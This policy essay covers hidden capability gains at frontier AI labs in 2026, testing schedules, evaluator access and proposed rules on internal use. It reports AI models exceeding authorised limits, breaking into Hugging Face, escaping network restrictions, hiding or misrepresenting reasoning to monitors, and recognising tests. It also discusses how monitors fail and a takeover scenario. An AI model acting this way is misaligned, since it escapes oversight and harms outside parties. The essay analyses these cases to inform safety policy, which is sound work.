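Astra's hacking ability is better evidence of a threshold crossing. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

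On the ECI, Astra scored only about 4.5 points more than Fable 5, the best public model in August. Astra thus crossed OpenAI's most serious hacking threshold while the public index rose by an ordinary amount. OpenAI set the threshold and judged the crossing itself, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since the designation forced it to restrict its own product. Outsiders had almost four weeks' warning, so the lag only partly hid the crossing.

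### GPT-6.1 Astra and the view from inside

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The model was close to public release and the reported problem was its obedience, so it could have been only slightly more capable than the Astra that people were already using.

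The broadest claim about hidden capability came two months later. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them.

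OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the gap exists or said how large it is.

Two dozen sources are a lot, and their account fits the mathematical results. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people alarmed about a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter. For Anthropic, the estimate from METR's chart of about 5 AECI points is better evidence, but there is no equivalent estimate for OpenAI. Mills also attributes the Hugging Face attack to unreleased models, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it.

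### Which cases involve a hidden crossing

| Case | Best public models at the time | When outsiders learned of it | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting to GitHub, by 11 May | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | At least 10 weeks later | Small crossing hidden by the lag |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | 5 days later; OpenAI's role after 10 days | Poor containment of very capable agents, some of them public-level |
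| Anthropic's research model, date unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Poor containment |
| Astra's hacking ability, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Warning almost 4 weeks before release | Crossing by a model near release, partly disclosed |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | GPT-6 Astra | 8 September, when OpenAI announced the model | Hidden capability, no dangerous threshold |
| Riemann hypothesis, October and November | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 days after the last step | Hidden capability, no dangerous threshold |
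| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6 Astra | 28 September | Model near release, withheld for safety |

Only the GitHub incident, Astra's hacking ability and Claude Mythos Preview fit the argument well, and the unreleased model didn't cause serious harm in any of them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before outsiders got access to its hacking ability. The worst harm came from the Hugging Face intrusion, where better monitoring would probably have stopped a model well ahead of the public ones, just as it would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol.

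We can't tell from this list how common hidden crossings are. We know about these cases because a model affected somebody outside the company or because the company chose to publish. A model that gained a dangerous ability and did nothing noticeable with it would not be on the list.

The companies also announced achievements much faster than failures. Anthropic's mathematician published his proof four days after finishing it. OpenAI took ten weeks or more to mention the GitHub incident, though it celebrated the same model's mathematics in the meantime. Some of the delay is reasonable, since a company has to investigate an incident and fix the weakness before describing it. But OpenAI had fixed the problem and given staff access to the model again several weeks before it told anyone else.

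## Testing often enough that no step passes unseen

OpenAI discovered how persistent its long-horizon model was when the model posted to GitHub, and it discovered what its hacking agents could do as a group after they had broken into Hugging Face. A developer that tests checkpoints throughout a training run has a better chance of making such discoveries in a safer setting. The tests split the run's total gain into smaller steps, and the developer can stop after any step if the results look bad.

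### The schedules of 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

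If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the real threshold, the company would lock down access to it, and senior staff would consider deleting it.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in which it promised to test models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary, testers would first fine-tune the model for dangerous skills, then test it with and without its safety measures.

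Without this preparation, an unfinished model can look weaker than it is, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can fail a test of something it is able to do. Anthropic warned about both problems in its policy.

### Dividing a sixteenfold run

Suppose a training run ends with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor. That is two fourfold intervals or four twofold ones. If the run brings a gain of 8 points, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the model gains 4 points between tests on Anthropic's schedule and 2 points on OpenAI's. In general, if a run multiplies effective compute by $R$ and gains $s$ points, and the developer tests at every $I$-fold rise, then

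gain between tests $= s \times \ln I / \ln R$.

The largest untested step is this gain plus any capability the tests fail to draw out of the model. That hidden capability can be large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what these systems can do depends on how people prompt them, which tools they have and what other systems they interact with.

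Suppose the tests understate a model's ability by as much as a doubling of effective compute would add, which is 2 points in this example. The largest untested step is then 6 points when testing happens at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and 4 points when it happens at every doubling. Half of that 4-point step comes from weak testing, so better tests would reduce it as much as testing continuously.

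### What the safety buffer has to cover

Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to give a warning before a model reached the real threshold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model that just triggered the warning would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue safely during the tests.

For example, give the predecessor an effective compute of 1, and suppose it falls just short of the warning level. The threshold is then at about 6. The next test, at 4, triggers the warning, and the run can grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. For a buffer $B$ to be large enough,

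$I \times E \times G \le B$,

where $E$ is the factor by which the tests understate the model and $G$ is how much effective compute grows between saving the checkpoint and having the safeguards ready.

With $I = 4$ and $B = 6$, the product of $E$ and $G$ can't exceed 1.5. If the tests understate the model's capabilities by a factor of 2, the real threshold is at 3 instead of 6, and the run passes it before the test at 4. A twofold interval would have included a test at 2, in time to stop the run.

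The growth factor depends on how long testing takes. Suppose the run adds effective compute at a steady rate and takes 100 days to reach 16. It reaches 4 on day 25, and testers have about twelve days to report before it reaches 6. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks. A test of that length, started on day 25, would end on day 46, with the run at 7.4.

Adding safeguards takes longer still. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused training until the safeguards were ready, so the buffer had to cover only the tests. A developer that keeps training needs a buffer large enough to cover both the tests and the safeguards. If the safeguards in this example are ready 60 days after the checkpoint, the run has reached 13.6 by then, more than twice the threshold.

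Even strengthening existing safeguards can take weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company meant to release, while engineers secured its research systems and extended monitoring. On 18 August, many training and testing jobs involving GPT-6 Astra had yet to move to the more secure systems. After another model got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

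A pause also does nothing about theft, so security has to be ready before the developer trains the model.

### Gains that a compute schedule misses

Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if further training costing less than 1% of the original run could make it dangerous. A schedule that requires tests only after a fourfold rise in raw compute could miss that change, because the extra training would raise compute by only about 1%.

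Effective compute is meant to solve this by counting better methods as well as raw compute. Anthropic gave the loss on a set of test text as an example of how to measure it. But loss hardly reflects what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a testing schedule based on it could have missed most of the step from GPT-4o to o1.

Better tools cause a similar problem. If staff connect an existing model to a web browser and a system that runs code, it can do more than it could the day before, without further training.

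The tests every three months were meant to catch these gains. At 14 ECI points a year, a model's abilities can rise by 3.5 points between tests. At 29 points a year, the rate on METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, they can rise by more than 7. Testing at a fixed interval therefore allows larger untested steps as progress speeds up.

A better schedule would also include a test whenever a model has improved by a set amount on the developer's own tasks, and whenever staff give it significant new tools or access. During reinforcement learning, the developer already gets regular scores from the grader, so it can notice an unusually fast rise in them without waiting for the next full evaluation.

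### METR's case for testing before internal use

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that concentrate on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while still inside the company if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues its own goals and sabotages later research. A test after months of internal use can't prevent harm during those months.

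METR also compared how easily a company can undo each decision. The company can withdraw a public model or stop its staff from using an internal one, but once it has trained a model, the risk of theft remains even if nobody uses the model.

METR therefore proposed that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, METR said, they should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to keep testing before release, because those tests still protect against misuse by customers.

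A model has to run before anyone can measure it, so the proposal to test early reduces the risk only if the testing environment is secure. The Hugging Face intrusion later made this obvious, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation or contact agents they should be kept apart from.

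### What the companies require now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months instead of tests at set increases in compute. Each report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

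If Anthropic finds that it is using such a model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes this finding, even if staff began using the model earlier, so a late test also delays the disclosure. A designated official approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic discusses whether decisions to use the riskier models internally still look reasonable.

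Anthropic can do more than the policy requires, as it did when it reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use. But at 29 AECI points a year, progress over six months is more than 14 points, so Risk Reports alone come too rarely to catch a step.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objects that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

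OpenAI tightened its practice after the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise them. In November, the company described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model can move to the next. This is close to what METR proposed, although OpenAI conducts the review itself.

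METR's 2025 essay listed Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework among the policies that focused on testing before release. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can check a developer's judgment, but they have usually had only a week or two with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The table shows some of them.

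| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
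| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and asks readers to check the original documents. Many companies don't disclose these times, so the list may not be typical. Evaluators may also receive an earlier checkpoint than the one the public gets.

Evaluators did not get more time to test models that were larger steps. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, a 5-point step on the ECI, while METR had access to GPT-5, a 2.5-point step, four weeks before its release. Only the time for GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under an EU code of practice.

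Frequent releases make long tests harder to arrange. Anthropic improved on its best public model about every 52 days in the year to June 2026, so a four-week evaluation of each new model would take up more than half the time before the next one. Evaluators who stay inside the company between releases would not have to start again with every model.

OpenAI began to try this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training checkpoints.

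That is far more than three working days, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

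Longer visits have already been useful for testing safeguards. METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI later in the year. They found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

### How a test can miss a step

A test can miss a large gain if it is too easy or too hard for the model. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, a gain that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on one benchmark raises it only from 95% to 98% on an easier one. With 100 tasks, chance alone can move the easier score by about 2 percentage points, so the developer could mistake the gain for noise. On a benchmark that is too hard, the same gain raises the score only from 2% to 5%, which is also easy to miss.

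In Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's AECI score was 6.6 points wide, nearly three times the gain from that model to Mythos 5. Scores near the top of the scale and widening intervals are both signs that a developer needs harder tests.

A test can also be too narrow for the threshold. OpenAI's hacking benchmark was supposed to measure agents separately, so it would have missed what Wijk and colleagues found agents could do as a group. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the abilities of a large group of models working together might be hard to predict. To measure these abilities, a developer has to test many connected agents, preferably in an isolated network. The usual sign of a narrow test is that a model does something in ordinary use that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did.

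Even good test results can arrive too late. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, staff had already had a version of it for at least six days. Until then, OpenAI had required monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. It now required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It confirmed the level on 1 September. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, so it needed the answer before training reached that level. Publishing the dates of the first internal use and of each dangerous-capability test would let outsiders spot such delays.

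A model that detects a test is the hardest case, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In its current policy, Anthropic likewise declines to guarantee that it can keep showing its models won't commit sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

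Running the same kind of test more often would not solve this, because the model could recognise each one. Records of real work are harder for a model to dismiss as a test. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will therefore examine whether models have tried to undermine their developer during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. But these records exist only once staff are using the model, and METR wanted testing to happen earlier.

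## Choosing rules for the time between training and release

A developer that tests every checkpoint can still keep the results to itself and use the model internally for months before releasing it. A regulator could make the developer report what it has, admit outside evaluators, wait before using the model, release the model before using it internally, or stop training stronger models until it meets some condition. Some of these rules shorten the release lag, but others can lengthen it by accident.

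### What the laws require on internal use

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the two laws treat internal use almost identically. Both define deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines.

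| Rules | What developers owe on internal use | Who receives it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries only, without the test data |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same summaries, plus registration every two years | Department of Financial Services | Same as California, and limited to models with a link to New York |
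| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits from January 2028 | Auditors | Audits check that a company follows its safety plan, not that the plan is good |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents | European regulators | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

An early version of SB 53 would have made the quarterly summaries public. Transformer reports that lawmakers dropped this requirement after fierce opposition from companies. A single adviser in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services now reviews the summaries, and even the governor can't force a company to act on them.

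Quarterly summaries would probably have given California some warning of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had a model of that class for 105 days before the public did, so at least one summary would have been due before the public got access. But Anthropic announced the model after only 42 days, and the chance that a summary would have been due before then is a little under half. The summary also wouldn't have had to include any scores.

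Incident reports are due sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But few events qualify. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks even the Hugging Face intrusion would not have been reportable under any of the three state laws.

### Where internal models escape the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, one of which is uncertainty about which models the rules cover. A system that helps build its successor is useful to the company, but the company can also call that work research. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built and used purely for scientific research. One of the Act's explanatory notes also treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think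 this covers most internal frontier models, but they conclude that regulators would receive only the high-level framework for these models. If the note applies as written, companies would seem to have to submit the detailed report too, but this has not been tested.

Disclosure rules can also miss changes made after a model is assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. The model may be much more capable by March, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, so it can treat each one as minor and disclose none of them.

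The last gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials would have to know that the developer had a model worth examining before they could use this power. New York's register lists companies but not the models they use.

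Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) was more hopeful about existing law. It reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and EU and found that most could be read as covering internal use, because "deploy" need not mean public release. That reading helps less with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which came later and define "deploy" more narrowly. Apollo also recommended that companies test a model for scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend) and write a system card before deploying it internally. Companies would share the card with selected staff and government agencies, and set up a board to oversee internal use.

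Kwon and Casper suggest deciding whether a model counts based on what it does, such as work the company relies on, or how much computing it has used while running. Computing would be easier for regulators to check, but a model could use a lot of it on harmless work or do something dangerous with very little.

More detailed reports would not help much if companies wrote them only to satisfy the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any reporting requirement could keep a reluctant company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

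Disclosure laws can also increase the lag. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay connected with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that SB 53 requires its fullest report before public release. A company can postpone that work by keeping the model internal. One penalty Kwon and Casper list, blocking a company's releases until it complies with the rules on internal use, has the same flaw. Customers would wait while the company's staff kept using the model, unless the regulator stopped internal use too.

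Dario Amodei's proposed legislation would avoid some of this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could then block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. That is much stronger than disclosure, because regulators could act on the assessment before staff had spent months using the model.

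### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works at the company doesn't have to guess which documents to request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and giving them ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes desks in the company's offices, access badges, and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams.

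Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear plants, where inspectors from the US regulator work on site and see monitoring data in real time. These supervisors and inspectors work for authorities that can order a company to make changes. An organisation like METR can publish a warning or leave, but it needs a regulator's backing to stop a training run.

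Evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. thezvi welcomes the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but says neither company has given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

The right to publish has limits too. Infobae reports that Anthropic would have no editorial control, except that it could remove sensitive information. It couldn't remove findings just for being unfavourable. A company can keep that promise and still remove the evidence that would make an unfavourable finding convincing. For example, readers couldn't repeat the calculation in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed after the redactions.

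Redaction would do less damage if companies and evaluators agreed in advance on a short list of facts that would never be redacted. The list could include the date of first internal use, the date of each dangerous-capability test, and whether the model passed a threshold.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Diario TI reports that after training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

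If each generation needs its predecessor's help, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. A fixed wait also has more effect as progress speeds up, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. At 14 ECI points a year, a 60-day wait leaves researchers with a model about 2.3 points weaker than the one they would otherwise use. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, the wait lowers productivity by about 18%. At 28 points a year, the same wait lowers it by about a third.

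Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a 14-day wait, which the company may lengthen over time. On the same assumptions, at 14 points a year, the 14-day wait lowers research productivity by only about 5%.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

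Even 60-day waits may not delay AI progress much. Six of them would add nearly a year if research stopped during each one, but researchers can carry on with the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The exact delays depend on a speculative model, but researchers can keep working during a wait whether or not that model is right.

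Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company is waiting. Anthropic says it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has no such backing, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. That can be hard to decide, because a tool that finds broken training tasks, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

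annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that is easier to check. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, perhaps 10 at first and rising to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. An auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, for instance if the company needed the new model to counter one that was already causing damage.

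The hash fixes the starting date. A ban on nearly all internal use is easier to enforce than a ban on one kind of research. The broader ban would also have covered more of the damage a new model can do inside a company, such as leaking data or attacking other networks. An auditor would still need access to the company's computers to see which model staff were running, and the model could misbehave during the safety tests, as OpenAI's agents did.

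annawang would let training continue during the wait. Blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and ideas would pile up for the next run, as they may have done at OpenAI before its pretraining sped up in 2026. A pause in training can therefore *increase* the size of the next step unless the rule also limits the run that follows.

### Requiring release first

A waiting period doesn't give the public access to the model. The company could spend a 60-day wait preparing a release, or it could keep the model internal and start using it for research on day 61. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused general release of new frontier models. During such a pause, a 14-day wait will end long before outsiders can use the model.

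On 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to Amodei with an amendment. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release, but the 90 days would start only at release. Jacob Brinton, who estimated Anthropic's average internal–public gap, has proposed a simpler rule, under which companies could use only released models for research.

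The table below applies these rules to the first Mythos-class model. It assumes that each waiting period would have started on 24 February 2026, when staff got the model, and that the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June would have counted as that model's public release.

| Rule | Earliest use for capability research | Compared with public release |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February | 105 days before |
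| 14-day wait | 10 March | 91 days before |
| 60-day wait | 25 April | 45 days before |
| 90-day wait | 25 May | 15 days before |
| Released models only (Brinton) | 9 June | Same day |
| 90 days after release (Patel) | 7 September | 90 days after |

Anthropic would probably have released the model earlier if its own research had depended on the release date. A release-first rule is appealing largely because it gives a company a strong reason to shorten the time between training and release without a regulator having to set a deadline.

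Patel expects the lag to grow without such a rule. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, deal with legal questions and train the model in skills that the company's researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes effort away from the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. For now, however, holding a model back still has a downside. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from the public between February and June.

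AI Futures Notes had made a related argument in the summer. It describes an AI that automates research inside a company and builds a stronger successor, which later gains the ability to take over. If the first AI has goals that its developers didn't intend, it can pass them on long before the successor's public release. Safety tests that only delay the release would then come too late. The delay would also give the public less time to understand the technology and leave outside researchers with weaker models to study. The essay tentatively advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

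### Misuse and rivals

One objection to releasing first is that more people could misuse the model. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already believe their companies' most advanced models can't be released safely. Patel replies that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, it certainly shouldn't trust that model to build the next one.

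This is a good reply if the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, but it is weaker if the danger comes from users. A company might reasonably let a few vetted chemists work with a model that could help a terrorist if it were released. Before a public release, the company must also stop millions of strangers from tricking the model, which it doesn't need to do to use the model for research. This counts against Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

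AI Futures Notes accepts that if a model poses a real risk of catastrophe, delaying its release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It leaves open whether delay helps over the following one to five years, because early release also lets more defenders use the model and shows people what it can do. According to the essay, attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. The essay also considers deliberately keeping the gap large so that defenders always have better models than attackers, but raises the concern that this would take great discipline and that a sudden jump in public models would then hit an unprepared society.

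According to the essay, helping rivals could be the biggest drawback of early release. Other companies could use the model for research or distill it into their own models, which would speed up the whole field and reduce the leader's advantage. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. This would make it less useful to foreign companies that don't have to obey the waiting period, although they could still train their models on its answers to other questions.

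A release-first rule also has to define what counts as a release. In Patel's example, releasing Fable is enough to allow research with Mythos, although Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. That restriction is sensible for preventing crime, but it means the rule would shorten the lag much more for ordinary skills than for dangerous ones. Software maintainers would still need a programme like Project Glasswing.

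A company in a race might also lower its safety standards for release so that it can start the 90 days sooner. Someone outside the company would have to approve the safeguards first. Otherwise, a rule meant to expose dangerous models could lead companies to release them too early.

### Common limits on scaling

None of the rules so far directly limits how strong the next model can be. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a common limit that would tie further scaling to how well developers understand their models' behaviour. Amodei's version uses checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.

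A shared limit would reduce the pressure on a cautious company, since its rivals would have to meet the same conditions. If developers had to stop at a threshold until they had the required evidence, the limit could also cap overshoot, because a model could pass the threshold by no more than it gains between two tests. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power. A limit on computing power alone would not cap the size of the step, because it does not cover gains from better algorithms and data.

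It is hard to choose what a rule should measure. According to Infobae, Amodei admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. A rule that required real understanding might therefore stop scaling immediately. If the rule accepted good test results instead, a model that recognised the tests could satisfy it. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a government agency and gives no figures. A limit based on OpenAI's log-perplexity would be easy to quantify but would miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

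Companies may also need permission to cooperate. Infobae reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant rivals an exemption from competition law so they can discuss limits. He would later seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He compares this agreement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible. A secret training run would be harder to detect than a missile silo, so countries would have good reason to doubt one another's promises.

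A common limit might even make the industry curve less smooth. If several companies had to stop at the same threshold and regulators then let them all continue on the same day, their next models could arrive together instead of at staggered times. The curve would stay flat for months and then jump. Regulators could avoid this by letting each company continue when its own evidence was ready.

### Which rules change the step and which change the lag

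Of these options, only common limits directly reduce the size of a step, and they work only if developers test often enough to stop in time. A waiting period can make later steps smaller by slowing the research that leads to them, but it does not make the model being held back any less capable.

Release-first rules reduce the lag the most. They remove the company's head start in research, though the public version may lack the most dangerous skills. A wait on all internal use, like annawang's, also shortens the lag if the company prepares its release in the meantime. Amodei's version shortens only the period in which the model can speed up the development of its successors, because staff could still use it for other work.

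Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators only reveal a step or a lag, unless a regulator has the power to act on the information. Under current state laws, mainly a few officials see the details of internal use. But the other rules can't work without some of this information, since nobody can enforce a 90-day wait without knowing when it began.
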